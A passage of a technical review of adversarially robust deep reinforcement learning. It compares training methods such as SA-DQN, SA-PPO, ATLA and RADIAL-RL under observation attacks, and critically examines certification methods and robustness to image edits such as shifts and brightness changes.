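| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DQN (convex relaxation) | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

Relaxation was clearly better on RoadRunner. The PGD-trained agent earned a quarter less natural reward than plain DQN, and attacks cut its reward by a further 40%. The relaxation agent lost almost no reward in either condition.

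On Freeway, the better choice depends on how often attacks occur. The relaxation agent scored 30.0 with or without an attack, while the PGD-trained agent scored 33.9 without one and 23.7 with one. If fewer than about 38% of games were under attack, the PGD-trained agent would have the higher average score.

Plain DQN is unusually fragile, which helps explain why the penalty makes such a difference. Sun and colleagues compared a Pong agent with a CIFAR-10 image classifier of similar design, using the same 100-step PGD attack with an epsilon of 0.005. The attack could force a randomly chosen action on the agent every time, but a chosen label on the classifier only 15% of the time. They point out that classifier training pushes the correct label's score away from the others, while DQN training only fits the Q-values, which may be close together. The SA-DQN penalty adds a margin between the Q-values.

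### Why the better variant differs

The Atari evidence for relaxation is strong because the PGD test should have favored the PGD-trained agent, yet that agent still lost more reward.

One likely reason is the number of pixels. A gradient search over thousands of them can easily miss the worst frame, while a guaranteed bound covers every frame in B(s). An epsilon of 1/255 also keeps that bound fairly tight. The PPO tasks have far fewer coordinates, which makes the search easier, and their epsilons are larger relative to the observations, which loosens the bounds. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test these factors separately.

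The evidence for SGLD on PPO is weaker. The main table compares one agent per variant, and only the gap on Humanoid, 1,383, is large. The gap on Hopper is only 179, and reward can change by more than that within a single training run. In the 2021 paper, one Hopper agent's reward under the RS attack fell from 3,181 to 2,244 during the last fifth of its training.

The most damaging attacks on SA-PPO in 2020 also relied on the policy's gradients, so gradient masking may have inflated the SGLD agents' scores. Running the SA-RL attack on those agents could have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only on SA-PPO agents trained with convex relaxation. Their 2021 results therefore don't show whether the SGLD agents would still outscore the convex-relaxation agents under SA-RL.

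### SA-PPO under learned adversaries

The table shows how SA-PPO's reward fell as the attacks improved. The SA-RL results come from Zhang and colleagues and the PA-AD results from Sun and colleagues. The last column gives plain PPO's lowest reward under any of the attacks.

| Task | SA-PPO, no attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Plain PPO, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 160 |
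| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 | −660 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | −2,580 |

SA-PPO still had a higher worst-case reward than plain PPO in every task, but the margin varied greatly. On Walker2d, it was 1,822 when SA-RL was the strongest attack and 238 once PA-AD was included.

SA-PPO was most robust on HalfCheetah, where it kept 69% of its natural reward under PA-AD. But its natural reward there was only about half of plain PPO's. A designer would accept that loss only if they considered attacks quite likely.

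The 2021 Walker2d figures for RS and SA-RL are probably too favorable to SA-PPO. The convex SA-PPO agent has the same natural reward and standard deviation in the 2020 and 2021 papers, so it appears to be the same agent. In the 2020 paper, RS reduced its reward to 2,168 and RS+MAD reduced it to 2,076. In the 2021 paper, RS reduced it only to 3,808 and SA-RL to 2,908. RS, an older and supposedly weaker attack, therefore did more damage in 2020 than SA-RL's learned adversary did in 2021. Both papers give the same epsilon, so the difference probably lies in how well the researchers trained or ran the attacks.

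### Training with a learned adversary

A natural response to learned attacks is to train against them. Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which repeats two steps:

1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays on altered observations and updates its policy with PPO.
2. The agent stays fixed while the adversary practices lowering the agent's reward, and PPO updates the adversary.

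This differs from the earlier adversarial training because the attacker plans ahead and adapts as the agent improves. They tried it with ordinary feedforward networks and with LSTMs, which can use past observations. They also combined the LSTM version with the SA-PPO penalty. The results predate PA-AD:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
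| ATLA, feedforward | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Plain PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

In the paper's results, ATLA with a feedforward network was less robust than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the text says it outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d.

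Memory alone did not make agents robust either. The plain LSTM agent's worst reward was negative on HalfCheetah and Ant. The LSTM agent trained with ATLA scored slightly higher than SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, though both differences could be due to chance, and much lower on Ant. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in the network matter more on tasks with many coordinates, and that SA-PPO's penalty addresses those errors directly.

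The LSTM version of ATLA combined with the penalty had the highest worst-case reward on every task. Adding the penalty raised that reward by 548 on Hopper, 2,321 on HalfCheetah and 3,049 on Ant, but only 20 on Walker2d. The combination also avoided most of SA-PPO's loss of natural reward on HalfCheetah.

The comparison doesn't include an LSTM trained with the penalty but without an adversary, so it can't show how much of the combined method's success depends on the learned adversary.

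The combined method used SGLD instead of convex relaxation, which takes a lot of computation for LSTMs, and ran it for only two steps. SGLD extends easily to networks that are difficult to bound, a practical advantage that is not visible in the 2020 results.

On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty weight κ as high as 1, but no value they tried made SA-PPO as robust as their ATLA agent. At κ = 1, SA-PPO's natural reward was only 1,436.

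### Training against PA-AD

Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL adversary in ATLA with their stronger attack, PA-AD, and called the result PA-ATLA. The table gives only the lowest reward across the attacks tested, which now include PA-AD.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
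| PA-ATLA | 1,529 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

The PA-AD attack removed much of ATLA's advantage. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's worst-case reward was only 64 higher than SA-PPO's, although ATLA's natural reward was far higher. PA-ATLA was the most robust on all four tasks, with natural rewards between 3,449 and 6,289.

Some of PA-ATLA's lead may come from testing it with the kind of attack used in its training. Under SA-RL, which ATLA trains against, ATLA scored slightly higher than PA-ATLA on every task. A new attack could lower PA-ATLA's score, as PA-AD lowered ATLA's.

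By 2021, SA-PPO alone was no longer the most robust way to train a PPO agent. Its penalty remained useful as part of larger methods, such as ATLA and the WocaR-RL method described earlier.

### RADIAL-RL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel, 2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, the main competing method to SA-DQN. Like SA-DQN, it trains on guaranteed bounds. Its training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and a loss computed with interval bound propagation (IBP).

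The DQN version penalizes overlap between the possible Q-values of different actions. Suppose the agent took action *a*, and let *D* be the amount by which its Q-value exceeds that of another action *y* on the true frame. If *D* is positive, the penalty for *y* is

D × max(0, the upper bound on Q(y) − the lower bound on Q(a) + D/2)

If *D* is zero or negative, there is no penalty.

Suppose "up" has a true-frame value of 0.8 and a lower bound of 0.7, while "down" has a true-frame value of 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.8. Then *D* is 0.2, and the penalty is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.04. If "down" instead had a true-frame value of 0.79 and an upper bound of 0.99, the ranges would overlap more, but the penalty would be only about 0.003, because choosing "down" by mistake would lower the value by only 0.01. SA-DQN would still require its full margin *c* between these two actions.

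Oikarinen and colleagues tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN with ten-step PGD at the training epsilon of 1/255 and at two larger ones:

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
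| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

At 1/255, the two methods tied on Pong and RoadRunner, and RADIAL-DQN did better on the other two games. Its score of 33.4 on Freeway shows that training on guaranteed bounds need not reduce natural reward as much as SA-DQN did there. The methods differed more clearly at larger epsilons. On RoadRunner at 3/255, SA-DQN lost more than half its reward, while RADIAL-DQN lost about a tenth.

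RADIAL-DQN also trained faster, taking 17 hours in total compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. It used plain IBP, which Zhang and colleagues had rejected as unstable.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried penalizing a strict upper bound on the loss under attack. The overlap penalty worked better for DQN, although it isn't a strict upper bound. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) later built a curriculum-based method on RADIAL-DQN and used the overlap penalty for the same reason.

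The overlap penalty doesn't work for continuous actions, so RADIAL-PPO uses a strict bound instead. Training raises the minimum probability of good actions within B(s) and lowers the maximum probability of bad ones. The table gives the natural reward and the reward under MAD at the training epsilon. MAD is the only attack in this comparison.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
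| Plain PPO | 2,741 / 1,524 | 3,635 / 1,283 | 5,566 / 1,484 |
| SA-PPO | 3,585 / 3,165 | 3,776 / 3,264 | 4,175 / 4,173 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 / 3,252 | 5,252 / 4,475 | 4,724 / 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO clearly did better on Walker2d, while the differences under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah were small. But the MAD attack is too weak to show which method is more robust. In 2020, it reduced the reward of a convex SA-PPO agent on Hopper only to 3,443, while RS+MAD reduced the same agent's reward to 1,224.

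Some rewards rise under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the agent's original action may not have been the best one. In the 2021 tests, for example, SA-PPO on Ant earned a reward of 4,292 without interference and 4,986 with random noise, so its undisturbed behavior was evidently far from optimal.

### Stronger attacks on the Atari agents

Sun and colleagues attacked released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents with PA-AD and a longer version of PGD. Both attacks used 30 steps of size epsilon/10, three times as many steps as the standard test.

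At 1/255, PA-AD lowered SA-DQN's reward on RoadRunner from 46,440 to 38,652, a 17% loss that did not appear in the 2020 tests. On BankHeist, none of the attacks noticeably affected SA-DQN.

Sun and colleagues measured much lower rewards for RADIAL-DQN at 3/255 than Oikarinen and colleagues had reported. On RoadRunner, its reward fell to 9,808 under the longer PGD attack and to 1,366 under PA-AD, compared with the 39,560 reported earlier. The two groups may have tested different versions of the agent, since its natural reward on BankHeist was 1,060 in one paper and 1,350 in the other. The lower rewards still make RADIAL-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN at larger epsilons less certain, because Sun and colleagues did not test SA-DQN at 3/255.

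Ordinary agents can also lose much more reward under a stronger attack. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a plain A3C agent earned 1,103 on BankHeist under PGD with an epsilon of 1/255, almost as much as without an attack. They suggested that its network's max-pooling layers and more random training made it less sensitive. But with PA-AD at the same epsilon, Sun and colleagues cut the reward of a plain agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, from 1,228 to 436.

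### Simplified games and small networks

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both played simplified versions of the Atari games, with fewer inputs and outputs, which makes robust training easier. According to Sun and colleagues, both agents received a single frame instead of the usual four. SA-DQN also chose from only six actions, or four in Pong.

Sun and colleagues therefore also tested the penalty with A2C on BankHeist, using four frames and the full set of actions. The attack reward is the reward under PA-AD, which was the strongest attack on every agent.

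| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| SA-A2C | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA-A2C | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

The PA-AD paper calls SA-A2C ineffective against its attack, but SA-A2C kept nearly twice the reward of the plain agent at an epsilon of 1/255. The gap between SA-A2C and PA-ATLA-A2C at that epsilon is small enough to be due to chance. The penalty still helped in the harder version of the game, although it lowered natural reward by 16%. Adversarial training also helped, which is further evidence that its failures in 2020 depended on the setup.

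The networks in all these tests are small. The feedforward PPO policies have about 5,000 weights for Hopper and 30,000 for Humanoid. The usual DQN network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO with a considerably larger image network on three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels. They trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on the full range of levels. In Fruitbot, a PGD attack at 5/255 reduced plain PPO's score from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL-PPO's score fell only from 26.1 to 25.8. This shows that training on guaranteed bounds can work with a larger network, but the comparison did not include SA-PPO.

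### Reused and retrained baselines

Scores for SA-PPO and SA-DQN are not always comparable between papers, because some researchers reuse released agents and others train their own. Sun and colleagues attacked agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. For SA-PPO and ATLA, the scores Sun and colleagues report under the older attacks are identical to those in the 2021 paper, and only the PA-AD scores are new.

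Oikarinen and colleagues appear to have retrained their PPO baselines, with about 4.1 million steps for every agent instead of the 2 million that Zhang and colleagues used on Hopper and Walker2d in 2020. Oikarinen and colleagues also used an epsilon of 0.075 instead of 0.05 when training on Walker2d. Their plain PPO agent earned 3,635 on Walker2d without an attack, compared with 4,620 in the 2020 paper. RADIAL-PPO's 4,475 under MAD should therefore be compared with the 3,264 that SA-PPO earned in the same experiment, not with the 4,343 that the convex SA-PPO agent earned in 2020.

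## What can be proved about a trained agent

A certificate is a proof that covers every observation in B(s). Unlike a good score in an attack test, it holds against every attack within the same epsilon, including new ones. For a trained agent, researchers have tried to prove that:

- the action in a given state cannot change,
- the action in a given state can change only by a limited amount, or
- the return of an episode cannot fall below a given number.

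Users care mostly about the return, which is also by far the hardest of these to certify.

### Certifying the actions of a DQN agent

For a DQN agent, the upper bounds from convex-relaxation training can also prove that no allowed change to a frame will change the agent's action. Suppose the agent chooses "up" on a Pong frame, and the bounds on the other actions' lead over "up" are −0.05 for "down" and −0.2 for staying still. Both bounds are negative, so the choice of "up" is certified. If the bound for "down" were 0.03, the choice would not be certified, even if no altered frame would actually make the agent move down.

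Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the share of steps with a certified action, over 50 episodes with an epsilon of 1/255:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN (convex relaxation) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rate of 0 does not show that an attack exists. On Pong, the PGD-trained agent and the adversarially trained agent both have a rate of 0, but under attack the first kept its perfect score of 21 while the second fell to −21. A bound can be positive because the agent has a real weakness or just because the bound is loose, and bounds are usually very loose for networks that were not trained to keep them low. The PGD-trained agent may be safe on every Pong frame, but this calculation cannot prove it.

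The certification rates for the convex-relaxation agents also suggest a difference in robustness between RoadRunner and BankHeist that the PGD tests did not show. The stronger PA-AD attack lowered the reward on RoadRunner, where more than half of the agent's actions were uncertified, but had no noticeable effect on BankHeist, where nearly all were certified.

An agent that always takes the same action has a certification rate of 1, even if that action is bad, so the rate is only meaningful alongside the natural reward.

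### From certified actions to a certified score

If every action in an unattacked game is certified, the score is certified too. The adversary cannot change the first action, so the game reaches the same second frame as it would without an attack. The adversary cannot change the action there either, and so on to the end. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to guarantee the agent's score in their Pong games.

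If the adversary changes the action at even one uncertified step, the agent may enter states that the unattacked game never reached, where nobody has computed a certificate. A certification rate of 0.984 on BankHeist therefore doesn't guarantee 98.4% of the score.

To certify the score anyway, a researcher would have to follow every action the adversary might induce. With *n* uncertified steps and *m* possible actions at each, there are mⁿ trajectories. The paper prints this as nᵐ, which makes the problem look far easier than it is. At RoadRunner's rate of 525 uncertified steps per 1,000, two possible actions at each uncertified step would give 2^525 trajectories over 1,000 steps, a 159-digit number. The printed formula gives only 525² = 275,625, which a computer could check.

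At BankHeist's rate, 1,000 steps include only 16 uncertified ones. If the agent has two possible actions at each of those 16 steps, there are 65,536 possible trajectories. Checking them all might be feasible if the simulator can return to saved positions and the altered games contain no more uncertified steps than the original. With six possible actions at each uncertified step, there are 2.8 trillion trajectories.

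Even if every game in a set is fully certified, the result covers only the starting conditions tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that certified image classifiers have a similar limitation, because they are verified on a fixed set of test images. But if 50 independently drawn games are all fully certified, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 94% of games drawn in the same way would be too.

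### Limits on how far an action can move

For a single state with continuous actions, a developer can usually prove only a limit on how far an adversary can move the action. Zhang and colleagues computed upper bounds on the straight-line distance between the normal action and any action an adversary could induce. Each action coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and the table gives averages over 50 episodes.

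| Task | Epsilon | Plain DDPG | SA-DDPG (convex relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 3.972 | 0.181 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2.612 | 0.050 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.787 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | 1.491 | 0.202 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 2.484 | 0.169 |

Hopper's action has three coordinates, so two actions can be at most 3.46 apart. The bound of 2.612 for plain DDPG is therefore weak, while the bound of 0.050 for SA-DDPG is tight. Plain DDPG's bound was calculated with CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds than the IBP used for SA-DDPG, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the gap.

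A tight limit on how much an agent's action can change does not guarantee a high return under attack. SA-DDPG has its smallest certified limit on Hopper, where attacks still cut its reward by 62%, and its largest on Inverted Pendulum, where it lost no reward. One reason may be that small errors add up until the hopping robot falls. The certified limits are also averages, and an attack may lead the robot into states where its action can change more.

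For PPO, the certificate limits the KL divergence between the normal action distribution and any that the adversary can induce:

| Task | Plain PPO | SA-PPO (convex relaxation) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.2 | 0.123 |
| Walker2d | 31.6 | 0.098 |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.53 |

The Humanoid figure for plain PPO would correspond to a shift of about 1,360 standard deviations in the mean action. It probably reflects a very loose bound more than the agent's true behavior.

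Hopper's KL bound of 0.123 corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(0.123/2) ≈ 0.25. With the earlier α of 19,802, Theorem 5 then limits the loss of return to about 4,900, which is uninformative because the whole return is at most 100. Using the exact distance for this shift, about 0.20, only lowers the limit to about 3,900. The KL bound would have to be roughly 2,400 times smaller, and hold in every state, to tell us anything about the return. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger penalty weight κ tightens the certificate but makes the agent perform worse.

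On Humanoid, the SA-PPO certificate is too weak to limit the total variation distance, because Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1.33 and the distance can never exceed 1. The agent still kept 73% of its reward under attack, compared with 33% on Hopper.

A direct proof would have to follow the range of possible actions through the simulator. Each range of actions produces a range of next states, which leads to a wider range of actions. If the range grew by 10% per step, it would be almost 14,000 times as wide after 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues left this problem to future work and suggested that only the simplest environments, such as Inverted Pendulum, might allow the calculation.

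### Certifying the return by adding noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid following the agent through its environment by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation at every step. An adversary's alteration only shifts the center of this noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the agent sees nearly the same distribution of observations with or without the attack, so the probability of any outcome cannot change much.

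Suppose the agent wins with probability *p* when there is noise but no attack. If the adversary can shift the observations by a total of ε, the agent still wins with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *x*. An agent that wins 90% of its noisy games is certain to win at least 61% under any attack with ε = σ. For games with many possible scores, the method bounds the probability of exceeding various thresholds and combines the results into a lower bound on the average score.

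This kind of guarantee came from image classification, where the attacker acts only once. In a game, the attacker can watch how the noise affects play and adjust its next alteration. Kumar and colleagues prove a new version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the statistical result behind the formula, that covers such attackers. They also show that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the game.

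The guarantee can be obtained without knowing the network's weights or the game's rules, but it applies only to the agent with noise added. Unlike in an SA-MDP, ε limits the ℓ2 norm of all the alterations in the episode together, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, and doing this for 1,000 frames gives about 10.4. To obtain the 61% guarantee against that attack, σ would have to be 10.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's input would be almost entirely noise. The method is better suited to an attacker who can alter only a few frames or a few pixels.

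### CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the adversary can change the agent's observation by up to ε in ℓ2 norm at every step. It certifies both the actions and the return of agents trained with Q-learning.

To certify actions, they average each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If Q-values run from 0 to 1 and the two highest averages are q₁ and q₂, the action cannot change as long as the alteration's ℓ2 norm is at most

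r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

With averages of 0.7 and 0.6 and σ = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.014. Changing every pixel by 1/255 moves the image about 24 times this distance. More noise enlarges the radius by increasing σ, but also tends to shrink it by bringing the two averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the agent and the task.

A Q-network's outputs are unbounded, so Wu and colleagues estimate a range from a large sample of states and clip the outputs to it. Clipping keeps the proof valid even if the estimate is poor, but it may change which action the agent chooses. The averages come from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Convex relaxation instead gives a certificate that is certain and applies to the original agent.

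CROP offers several guarantees for the return. The simplest is a lower bound on the noisy agent's average return. It subtracts an amount proportional to ε√H/σ, where *H* is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, this amount exceeds the entire range of possible returns once ε is more than about 4% of σ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be loose, and they also bound percentiles of the return, such as the median.

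Searching through the actions that an adversary could induce gives an absolute lower bound. The certified radii show where the action can change, so the search branches only at those steps. The number of trajectories can still grow exponentially when many steps are uncertified.

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on the Atari games Freeway and Pong, a highway driving simulation, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. RADIAL-RL had the strongest certificates on Freeway. On Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular pattern during play, so a designer could concentrate training on the vulnerable moments. Wu and colleagues also attacked the same agents, and the lowest returns were often close to the certified bounds. The true worst case lies between the two, so a small gap means that neither the attack nor the certificate could be much stronger.

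In 2019, Lütjens and co-authors proposed choosing the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value across all the states that could have produced the observation. A certificate for the Q-value alone would not be enough, because it covers the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong even without an attack.

### Pruning and the Theorem 5 bound

Pedley and colleagues (2025) return to Theorem 5, with no noise added to the observations. They measure the size of the weights in each layer and multiply these measures together to limit how fast the network's output can change with its input. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase this product, so pruning a fixed network cannot raise their upper bound on the loss of return. The proof covers Gaussian policies and policies that assign a probability to each of a finite set of actions.

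They conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust, but their proof covers only the upper bound on how fast the policy's output can change with its input. For example, a network with one input *x* and output relu(x) − relu(x) always outputs 0, so no false reading can change its output. Pruning the second term leaves relu(x), which changes by 1 for each unit of *x* when *x* is positive. The bound falls from 2 to about 1.4, while the actual rate of change rises from 0 to 1.

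The theorem also holds only at the moment of pruning, because later training can increase the remaining weights. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge this and prune repeatedly during training. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they report up to 25% higher certified robustness while keeping at least 95% of the original natural reward. Pruning may well be useful in practice, but improving such a loose bound by 25% would rarely make it informative.

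### Certificates for risk-averse users

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalizes variable returns:

(1/β) ln(the average of exp(βX))

Here *X* is the return and β is a negative number. When β is close to zero, the measure is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. If an agent is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, its average return is 0.5, but its risk-adjusted value with β = −0.6 is 0.43. A user with this β would prefer an agent that always earns 0.45 to this one.

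Li, Panda and Xiang extend the method in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which bounds the average return directly instead of one threshold at a time. Both methods add Gaussian noise to the agent's observations. An attack changes the probabilities of the possible trajectories, so Li, Panda and Xiang look for the lowest average return over all probability distributions within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This set includes every distribution that an allowed attack can produce, along with some that no attack can, so the minimum is a valid lower bound. The search reduces to a convex problem with two variables. They estimate the solution from sampled episodes and subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

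The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. This is less restrictive than it appears because, as Li, Panda and Xiang explain, the proof by Kumar and colleagues allows any attacker to be replaced by one who uses the whole episode's budget at the first step. That supports the assumption for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits used in the experiments. The method does not cover the ℓ∞ limit used in most SA-MDP work.

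For ℓ1 attacks, the allowed total variation distance from the unattacked distribution is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. With ε = σ this is 0.38, so an agent that wins 90% of its noisy games is guaranteed to win at least 52%. The formula from policy smoothing gives a tighter bound of 61% for the same agent.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Li, Panda and Xiang use noise with σ = 0.05 and values of ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.3 the allowed distance is 0.997, which lets almost all the probability move to the worst outcomes. The ℓ1 certificates therefore depend mainly on each policy's worst returns for most of the tested range. The printed algorithm applies the exponential after every step. The definition applies it once, to the total return, so a correct implementation must add up the rewards first.

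Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large ε. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The reason may be similar to what happens in a machine-maintenance problem, where the agent observes how worn a machine is and decides whether to repair it for a cost of 2 or wait and risk a cost of 5 if it deteriorates completely. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so when the machine is badly worn, a small error in the reading is less likely to make the agent wait. If the agent is too cautious, it makes so many unnecessary repairs that the certified value falls.

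## Perturbations that a small noise bound leaves out

Nearly all the scores and certificates described so far assume that each coordinate of an observation changes by at most epsilon. An agent can be robust to every such change and still fail when its camera tilts by a degree. Some critics consider this perturbation set too small, while others consider worst-case attacks too strong to train against. Defenders of SA-MDP training can reply that the model allows any perturbation set B(s), so the problem is the ℓ∞ box that researchers use in practice. The strength of that reply depends on whether training can search a different set or bound the network's output over it, and on whether any policy could do well against it.

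### Shifts, rotations and brightness

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on frames altered by small, simple image edits that don't depend on the agent. The agents were a plain double DQN (DQN with a correction for overestimated Q-values), SA-DDQN, which adds the SA-DQN penalty, and RADIAL. In BankHeist, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel along each axis. In Pong, the rotation was 3 degrees and the shift was two pixels along one axis and one along the other. The table shows how much of its score each agent lost, where 100% means the score fell to the game's minimum.

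| Edit | BankHeist, plain | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | Pong, plain | Pong, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression artifacts | 98% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Blur | 98% | 0.3% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Shift | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RADIAL lost at least 90% in every case. The penalty therefore gave almost no protection except against blur, but these figures don't show that it made agents worse. Nearly every agent scores close to the minimum at these strengths, so the table can't be used to rank them.

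Korkmaz's claim that plain agents are more robust rests on a second test, which varied the strength of the edits. Raising the brightness setting by between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent collapse but hardly affected the plain one. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the other settings imply, the smallest of these changes slightly exceeds the bound ε = 3/255. Yet in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, ten-step PGD at 3/255 barely affected SA-DQN in three of four games. Either PGD missed a harmful change as simple as brightening the whole frame, or the two groups' agents differed.

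Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated some of the edits on DQN and SA-DQN. (The lead author is not the Sun who developed PA-AD.) The table gives the agents' scores:

| Edit | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
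| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did worse than DQN only on rotated and shifted Freeway frames. Part of that gap may already exist on clean Freeway frames, where the 2020 SA-DQN agent trained with convex relaxation scored 30 and plain DQN scored 34.

Two later papers nevertheless state Korkmaz's conclusion without qualification. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the 2023 results as showing that certified adversarial training limits generalization, and *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) calls the limits substantial. The published scores support a weaker conclusion, that robustness within the pixel box usually doesn't carry over to these edits and sometimes comes with greater sensitivity to them.

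Korkmaz suggests that because gradient attacks add fine detail to an image, adversarial training protects mainly against fine-grained changes and leaves agents exposed to broad ones, such as a change in brightness. SA-DDQN's success with blur fits this explanation. Its loss of at least 96% of its score under compression artifacts fits less well, because those artifacts also affect fine detail.

### A perturbation set for camera errors

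Raising ε is a poor way to cover these edits. Suppose the Pong ball has brightness 230 and the background 90. Shifting the frame by one pixel changes some pixels at the ball's edge by 140 levels. A box with ε = 140/255 contains the shifted frame, but it also contains frames with the ball erased or drawn somewhere else.

A designer can instead define B(s) by the edits themselves. Here the defenders' reply works well, to a degree that depends on the edit:

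- **Shifts:** If a frame can shift by up to two pixels in each direction, B(s) contains only 25 images. Training can run the network on all of them and find the exact maximum, at a cost similar to that of ten-step PGD.
- **Brightness and contrast:** Each altered pixel is the original times a contrast factor plus a brightness offset. For a given frame, this is a linear layer with two inputs, the factor and the offset. The bounding methods can add that layer to the front of the network and compute bounds over a small rectangle of settings.
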